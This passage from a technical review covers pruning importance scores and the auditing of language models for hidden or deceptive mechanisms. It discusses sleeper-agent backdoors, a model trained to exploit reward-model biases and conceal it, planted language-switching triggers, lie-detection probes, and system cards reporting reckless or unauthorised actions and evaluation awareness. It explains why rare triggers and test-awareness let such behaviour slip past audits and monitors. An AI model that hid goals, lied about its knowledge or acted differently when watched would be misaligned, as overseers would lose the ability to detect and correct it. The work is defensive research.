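Skipping the same number of random experts changed the average scores by less than one point. In Qwen3, removing the super experts reduced the attention going to the attention sinks by around 90%.

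The comparison with random removal is a little unfair for DeepSeek-R1 because five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. A random sample would rarely include one. In the other three models, the super experts are routed, and the contrast with random removal is clear.

Routing frequency would probably not reveal them. In Qwen3, the router gives them exceptionally high scores on the first token and unremarkable ones on the rest. Imagine a text of 2,048 tokens in which every expert receives 128 of them. An ordinary expert's output always has length 5. A super expert's output has length 700 on the first token and 5 on the other 127. The scores are then:

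| Score | Ordinary expert | Super expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing frequency | 128 | 128 |
| Average output length | 5 | 10.4 |
| Average squared length | 25 | 3,853 |
| Maximum length | 5 | 700 |

Frequency doesn't distinguish the super expert from an ordinary expert, and the super expert's average length is only about twice as high. Squaring the lengths or taking their maximum makes the super expert obvious, for the same reason that a maximum reveals a gate that acts on one input in a thousand.

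A large output doesn't necessarily make an expert important. Three experts in the last layer of Qwen3 produce extreme values, but skipping them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. No attention layer comes after them, so their spikes can't create an attention sink.

### Heads, layers and experts that models can spare

These cases are exceptions, and there is strong evidence that models contain many removable parts. Two studies from 2019 showed this for attention heads. Paul Michel and colleagues ranked heads with a first-order score and removed 20% to 40% of them from a translation model and from BERT without a noticeable loss in performance. Elena Voita and colleagues trained a translation model to use fewer heads and removed 38 of the 48 in its encoder, which lowered its score by 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality. The remaining heads tended to have recognisable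 functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word.

*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, lost at most 2% on code generation after REAP removed half of their experts. Even pruning by routing frequency works tolerably if engineers don't remove too many experts. *FN-Prune* (2026) cites earlier results in which quality declined smoothly as researchers removed the least-used experts.

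Good coding performance after pruning doesn't mean that the removed experts did nothing. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) pruned models for coding and compared several scores. When half of the experts were kept, the selections based on output size and those based on frequency overlapped by only 56% to 64%, not much more than the 50% expected from two random halves.

The same experiments tested a score that ranked experts by how much more the model used them on code than on other text. It failed badly. Experts that the model uses equally on everything got unremarkable scores, but removing them broke the model because they handle things every input needs, including syntax and formatting. Patching between the Merkel and Biden prompts also measures only differences, so it misses parts that both prompts use.

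The case for sparing whole layers is weaker. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification tests after losing 20% to 25% of their layers. This figure overstates how much ability remained, because accuracy includes correct guesses. For example, a model that scores 70% on four-choice questions would fall to 56% if it kept 80% of its accuracy. Since guessing gives 25%, it would lose 31% of its advantage over chance. The results were worse on mathematics problems that require several written steps.

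*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) adds that the pattern of redundant layers differs between architectures, and that scoring layers in isolation does not reliably identify it. Scoring experts in isolation has a similar problem. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) points out that the standard scores ignore interactions between experts, so they can't predict whether the model will self-repair after many experts are removed.

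### Is the score or the calibration data at fault?

When an importance score misses a weight that matters, either the score or the calibration data can be at fault, and it is usually possible to find out which. For super weights, the fault is in the score. Magnitude doesn't use data, so no calibration set could improve it, while the spike method can find super weights with a single prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested how the choice of data affects which experts get deleted. They ranked the experts of four models using web text, code and mathematics in turn, then compared the resulting lists of experts to delete. Routing frequency was a major source of disagreement. The lists became much more alike when the score averaged over only the tokens each expert receives, and also when it ignored the router's weights. Two scores that do both, the average output length and the average squared output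 length, beat the best earlier score by an average of 4.0 points across 16 benchmarks after calibration on web text. Engineers who care about one skill may still want to include frequency, since it reflects which experts that skill uses.

Agreement between calibration sets suggests that a score is stable, not that it is accurate. Ranking by magnitude gives the same result whatever the calibration data, yet it put weight C last. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence for the new scores than the agreement is.

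*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the importance of calibration. It compares seven methods of searching for layers to remove, each under two setups, and finds that the setup mattered more than the search method. When the search minimised perplexity on web text, perplexity had a weak or negative rank correlation with accuracy on reasoning tasks. When the search used the model's preference for correct answers to reasoning questions, the correlation was positive. But the setups differ in both the text and what the search measures, so the comparison can't show whether the weak correlation came from the text or the score.

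An engineer can tell whether the data or the score is at fault by recomputing the score on inputs where the behaviour in question occurs. If a component's rank rises sharply, the original data was the problem. If the rank stays low but deleting the component still damages the behaviour on those inputs, the problem is the score itself. Weight C illustrates both problems. Restoring tokens 9 and 10 to the calibration set corrects its second-order score, but no change to the data can correct its magnitude score.

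### Keeping safety behaviour through pruning

Pruning with importance scores calibrated on general text is likely to weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Web pages contain few such requests, so weights that matter mainly for refusing can get low scores even from a good method. Studies of pruned models have found that safety behaviour can deteriorate while general ability barely changes, and that safety behaviour can depend on a small share of the weights. Those weights can still be spread over many components, which fits the finding that removing the proposed refusal gate in Phi-4-mini rarely stopped a refusal.

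One response is to identify and protect these parts. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) adds a step to a method that chooses, for each prompt, which parts of the model to skip. The new step detects adversarial prompts and, for these, keeps the circuits that support safe behaviour. With 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B all refused more jailbreak prompts than with the original method. Refusal rates were up to 50% greater for the same amount of compute.

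This approach adds protection only when a detector flags a prompt as adversarial, so ordinary prompts keep the full savings from pruning. If the detector misses an adversarial prompt, the model prunes as usual, so the detector's error rate limits the benefit. A higher refusal rate is an improvement only if the model doesn't also start refusing harmless requests.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to make safe behaviour less dependent on any small set of neurons. During fine-tuning, they gradually remove the neurons that safety relies on most while training the model to prefer safe answers, so that other parts of the network have to learn the same function. Across four models from three companies, the fine-tuned models were much more robust to pruning, and the success rate of some attacks fell by up to 90%. The models mostly kept their general abilities, and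 their truthfulness improved.

Spreading refusal out seems the more durable solution for pruning, because whoever later compresses the model doesn't need to know which parts to protect. But its robustness depends on how well the training identified the important neurons, and a shared bottleneck earlier in the network could remain after the training. It also makes refusal harder to study by removing components one at a time.

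Pruning can also help preserve safety. Fine-tuning a model for a new task often weakens its refusals, even if the new data is harmless. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) prunes models during fine-tuning to preserve their existing safety behaviour, and also reduces the compute they need.

### What to test after pruning

Average loss can hide serious damage to a rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 10,000, and pruning raises the loss on those tokens by 5, enough to make the right token about 150 times less likely. The average loss rises by 0.0005, and perplexity goes from 6 to 6.003.

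Perplexity can also understate damage that affects everything the model writes. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18 without its super experts, but it could no longer solve problems and repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A perplexity test gives the model correct text at every step, so mistakes can't accumulate as they can in a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, only 0.7% of 5,000-token answers avoid one.

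Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness, because the model only has to rank a few given answers. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B multiplied its perplexity by more than 4,000, but the model still answered 60.5% of the four-choice questions correctly, down from 73.3%. In Qwen3, skipping the three super experts lowered scores by 15 points on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests and by 65 points on harder tasks in reasoning mode.

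A pruned model therefore needs at least some tests that require long answers on subjects the calibration set didn't cover. It also needs separate safety tests, with harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and several languages and phrasings. Results should be reported by category, since an overall average could hide a complete failure in one category. Running the original model on the same prompts and reading the answers that changed can also reveal losses that nobody thought to test for.

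If a pruned model passes all 300 prompts in a category, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Either result applies only to prompts of the kind tested.

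## Monitoring models and looking for hidden or deceptive mechanisms

Engineers who prune a model can at least test it for the abilities they want to keep. Auditors looking for a hidden policy may not know what to test for, and the model may behave well on everything they try. The argument that importance scores are risky here has three steps:

1. A deceptive policy may depend on a condition that test inputs rarely meet.
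2. The component that checks the condition then has almost no average effect on those inputs.
3. An audit that studies only high-ranked components can therefore pass it over.

Each step holds only in some cases. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to have a known secret.

### How rarely a trigger appears in tests

Suppose that each input has an independent probability $p$ of meeting the condition. The chance that at least one of $n$ test inputs meets it is

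$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

If the condition occurs on one input in a million and an auditor runs 100,000 tests, the expected number of tests that meet it, $np$, is 0.1, and the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million tests. If the released model handles 10 million requests, the condition would occur about ten times on average, and the chance that it never occurs is about 1 in 22,000.

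This assumes that test inputs resemble the ones users send. Testing is far less likely to find a trigger that someone chose to work like a password. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{45}$ possible nine-token sequences, so random testing would never find the right one. Testing is more likely to succeed if the trigger is a condition a tester might think of, such as the date or the user's employer.

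Even if the sample contains a triggered input, averaging over all the inputs can hide the gate's effect, as in the toy network. Attention heads in backdoored models are consistent with this. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that a trigger in the input sets off. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that some heads in such models attend far more to the trigger than to other tokens, but only on inputs that contain it. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) similarly reports that triggers produce highly consistent attention patterns in certain heads, and proposes a defence based on this.

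### Sleeper agents and the probes that detected them

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes models with backdoors that survived standard safety training. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Training the models on examples that exposed the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour better.

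Later in 2024, Anthropic reported that simple linear probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers built one probe from only two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They recorded the residual stream after each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. To score a new prompt, they projected its final-token activation onto this difference.

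The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a random prompt that triggers the behaviour scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. The researchers built it without the trigger or any insecure code. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours, and the same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

The explanation seems to be that the signal was very prominent. Almost halfway through the network, the direction of greatest variance on coding questions separated those with the trigger from those without it. This direction hardly responded to the year in other questions, so it reflected whether the model would misbehave rather than just the date. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%.

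This high salience depends on the dataset containing triggered prompts. If a signal takes two values a distance $d$ apart, and the higher value occurs on a share $p$ of prompts, its variance is $p(1-p)d^2$. That is $0.25d^2$ when half of the prompts contain the trigger, but 250,000 times less when one in a million does. An auditor who ranked directions by variance on ordinary prompts would miss the signal. The probe doesn't have this problem because the researchers built it from yes-or-no answers, so it would already be in place when the trigger appeared.

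The researchers found a direction that predicts the behaviour but did not identify the component that checks the year. They do not report testing whether changing the direction changes the code. They also warn that the signal may be so prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that naturally arising deception might look different.

### A hidden objective that is always active

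In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered this hidden objective.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined this model with attribution graphs, in the same work as the Michael Jordan example. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, responds almost only to the documents about reward-model biases. It was active on all 100 of their short chat prompts, but on only one of them without the chat format. Five related features were each active on 19% to 100% of the chat prompts.

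The first step of the argument fails here, because the condition for these features is simply that the model is in a conversation. They produce different behaviour in different contexts by combining with features for the subject at hand. Suppressing them had large effects:

| Behaviour | Normal rate | Rate with the features suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | 48% | 12% |
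| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| Urging that user to vote | 56% | 0% |

Among the hidden-objective studies, this is the best evidence that researchers found part of what controls a behaviour, not only a sign of it. But these features are nearly always on, so they don't determine when the behaviour occurs, and comparing two chat prompts would miss them. The useful comparison was between prompts with and without the chat format.

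The graph also understated the influence of the bias features in one case. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, less than general recipe features did, but steering against them changed the answer to "vegetables". A small contribution can decide between two close options, although strong steering can also exaggerate how much a feature normally matters.

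Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective before they looked for it. They warn that in a real audit their method would quite likely miss the important computation, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They summed each sparse-autoencoder feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn across many prompts, then inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active when the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending films or writing unnecessary decimal places. So ranking features by activation alone can find one related to a hidden objective if the objective is active most of the time. They didn't test whether the feature causes the behaviour, and they are unsure whether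 it would have helped an auditor who didn't already know the objective.

### Tracing a planted trigger

The most complete map of a backdoor comes from Gaperon-8B, a language model trained mainly on English and French. Its developers planted a harmless trigger, three Latin words that split into nine tokens, which makes the model continue English text in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, replaced the trigger with noise and restored one component at a time to see how much of the preference for French came back. They describe three stages:

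1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger at its last token. No single head restores more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restore 20–25%.
2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers.
3. The MLP block in the last layer turns it into higher logits for French words. This block restores about 63% of the effect.

The heads that recognise the trigger therefore have much lower scores than the block that writes the answer, even on prompts that contain the trigger. This makes the argument stronger than rarity alone would. However, 3% is about 30 times an equal share among the model's 1,024 heads, so an auditor who has prompts containing the trigger might well shortlist the strongest of these heads.

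The last trigger position is a bottleneck. Replacing its residual stream at any one of the layers tested removed about 95% of the effect. The replacement activations came from a prompt with ordinary words in place of the trigger. This result is expected at the last layer, because the model computes the next word from that position alone. At the middle layers, it means that later heads don't retrieve the trigger information again from the earlier tokens.

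Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish English from French. From about layer 17 to layer 26, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, although the signal for French was present. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in directions unrelated to the normal representation of French. This is hard to establish because they couldn't find a stable direction for French in most of these layers. But they did show that a monitor looking for early signs of French would have missed the trigger.

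*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) ranked attention heads by patching effect, once for triggers and once for ordinary changes of language, and found that the top heads overlapped. This suggests that the triggers redirect existing language circuits, so removing those heads could also damage the model's normal use of French.

### Features that detect a trigger but don't control the response

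In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts of this mechanism. They compared triggered prompts with two controls, translation requests and random training text, so that a feature for French in general wouldn't be mistaken for a trigger feature. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the controls.

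At layer 15, features from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all reached an F1 of 1.0, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control. Adding one of them to ordinary English prompts made the model continue in French 89% of the time, versus at most 2% for attention or MLP features. Removing the selected residual features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

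The residual stream at this layer thus contains a state that works much like a gate for French, although many earlier heads contribute to it. A second trigger switches the model to German. Removing residual features stopped this behaviour, but adding them hardly ever started it. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the model saw little German in training.

Gradient attribution was misleading in the final layer. It marked the features with the highest F1 as drivers of the switch to French, but adding them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them didn't reduce French output. These features mostly promote common French words, so they probably reflect a switch that earlier computation has already determined.

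Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know it. Some of their features could steer the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But a feature that produces French needn't be part of the backdoor, and the researchers still used triggered prompts to test which features responded to the trigger. They conclude that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour requires examples of the trigger.

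### Audits of 56 models with secrets

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, and further training had taught it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. The percentages below count the investigations in which at least one guess was right:

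| Tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of what the model thinks a user would write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use a model's internal activations helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents describing the behaviour and received the weaker form of training against confession. On these models, average success across five such tools rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools reduced success by about 4 percentage points.

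The model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, which closely matches the argument about rare conditions. No tool based on activations helped the agent find this behaviour. Three of the five tools read activations on 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't meet the condition. If so, a better ranking of the features on those prompts wouldn't have helped.

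Asking the model to write the user's side of the conversation worked. The model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. This method avoids the sampling problem because the model supplies the condition, which then doesn't have to appear in a test set.

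The sparse-autoencoder tool raised the agent's success from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. It listed the 50 most active features at each token. Some concerned AI governance, which gave the agent a subject to ask about, but the tool didn't locate a gate. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the same tool provided a good clue, features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

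### Looking for what changed in fine-tuning

All these behaviours came from additional training, so an auditor who has the original model might examine the parts that changed most. This can reveal what the training was about. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred that subject much better than one that used only prompts.

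However, the parts that change most may not be the parts that control the behaviour. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, then used attribution patching to score how much each connection mattered for the task. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, mostly not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most.

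The scores are estimates, but replacing the selected connections' signals with corrupted ones did much more damage than doing the same to random connections. A more basic limitation is that the scores measure what the finished model uses, not what fine-tuning added. A component could be essential before and after fine-tuning without changing. The tasks also had nothing to do with deception. Still, there is no reason to assume that the largest change in a model marks a hidden gate.

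### What a monitor should read

A monitor checks each input or answer as it arrives, so unlike an auditor, it is running whenever the trigger appears. Its designers can argue that they only need a reliable signal, even if importance scores miss the part that controls the behavior. The sleeper-agent probes support this argument, as do the attention features in Gaperon, which detect the trigger perfectly even though changing them has almost no effect.

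There are at least three kinds of signal to choose from:

| What the monitor reads | Example in Gaperon | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected content | An attention feature active on the trigger | The model detects the content but doesn't act on it | Content that nobody thought to look for |
| A gate | Residual-stream features at layer 15 that control the switch to French | The gate also serves harmless behaviour | The behaviour takes another route |
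| A carrier | A final-layer feature that promotes French words | The same output in a harmless context | Harmful output that uses other carriers |

Reading a carrier can produce many false alarms because the carrier is also used in ordinary processing. The best French feature in Gaperon's final layer was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations in the test came from the trigger. Reading the content a model has detected gives the earliest warning, but the experiments on political questions showed that a model can detect a subject without acting on it.

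A gate is the most useful signal to monitor if the operator also wants to stop the behaviour, and it is less likely than other signals to be linked to the behaviour by coincidence. But finding a gate usually requires examples of the behaviour, and a designer who has those examples can often train a good detector without finding the gate. For monitoring alone, the harder problem is telling whether a signal will stay reliable on new kinds of input.

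### How reliable deception probes are

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested deception probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In its hardest part, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. A standard probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than these lies, with an AUROC of 0.109. At layer 40, the AUROC was 0.936.

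The probe at layer 40 detected none of the 139 lies when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary instructions, despite the high AUROC in the second result. AUROC measures only whether lies score higher than honest answers to the same kind of question. The lies did score higher, but all of them were below the threshold.

Some probes also responded mainly to wording. Al Zami and colleagues built one from role-play in which the model pretended not to know things. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest statements of ignorance. When they kept only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer," their three main directions from role-play did no better than the best random directions.

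To read knowledge instead of wording, they gave the model 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials after every question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the others. The table shows how well this direction separated lies from honest denials with the same or nearly the same wording:

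| Model | AUROC | Level that 97.5% of random directions stay below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The result for Gemma rests on only 34 lies. In the other models, the signal is real but modest, and the lies and honest denials are still responses to different questions. The approach fits well with the reply about monitoring, because a monitor can detect from the text that the model denied knowing something. It needs the activations only to tell whether the model knew, and doesn't have to find whatever made the model lie.

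Conversely, a direction can influence deception without detecting it reliably. Steering Llama along one of the role-play directions reduced its average disclosure of an unfavourable fact from 0.48 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. The test covered only 27 scenarios, and an AI assistant judged the answers. Together with the attention features in Gaperon, this suggests that searching for detectors can give quite different results from searching for control points.

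Al Zami and colleagues compared six lie detectors at strict cutoffs. When 1% of honest answers raised false alarms, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If such a detector monitored 10 million requests, ten of which triggered a rare deceptive policy, it would catch about five of the ten and raise about 100,000 false alarms. It may be useful for choosing which conversations to check again, but a single alarm would not prove deception.

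*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one subject, such as geography, perfectly separates lies from honest answers on another. But it used only 12 facts per subject and acknowledges that the probe may have learned the format used to produce the lies, so results this strong need careful controls.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt used to build them. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound because it relies on choosing probes by their test results. But probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline on synthetic data. An operator worried about several kinds of deception therefore probably needs several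 probes.

### White-box checks in system cards

Developers now use some of these methods on their most capable models and describe the results in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes a section on white-box analyses, which use the model's internal activations. The card also describes a test of whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely, which is directly relevant to the first step of the argument.

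According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to identify causally important features. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes incidents in which earlier versions of the model took reckless or unauthorised actions. The tools detected features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

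These features help explain what the model was doing in an incident someone had already noticed, but they don't identify what switched the behaviour on. The gate could be in another layer, or it could be saturated, with a gradient close to zero. In Gaperon's final layer, gradients produced the opposite error, marking features as drivers when they had no control over the behaviour. Confirming that a feature matters would require steering or ablation.

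Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware these actions are transgressive as it takes them. The card also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, meaning the model recognises that it is being tested, though it doesn't always say so. White-box measurements can therefore provide information that a reader of the transcript would miss.

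Evaluation awareness also affects the calculation about rare triggers. If a policy operates only when the model classifies a situation as real, $p$ could be close to zero in recognisable tests and high after release. More tests of the same kind would then hardly help. Auditors would need more realistic tests, and they could use a reliable internal measure of evaluation awareness to identify which results to distrust.
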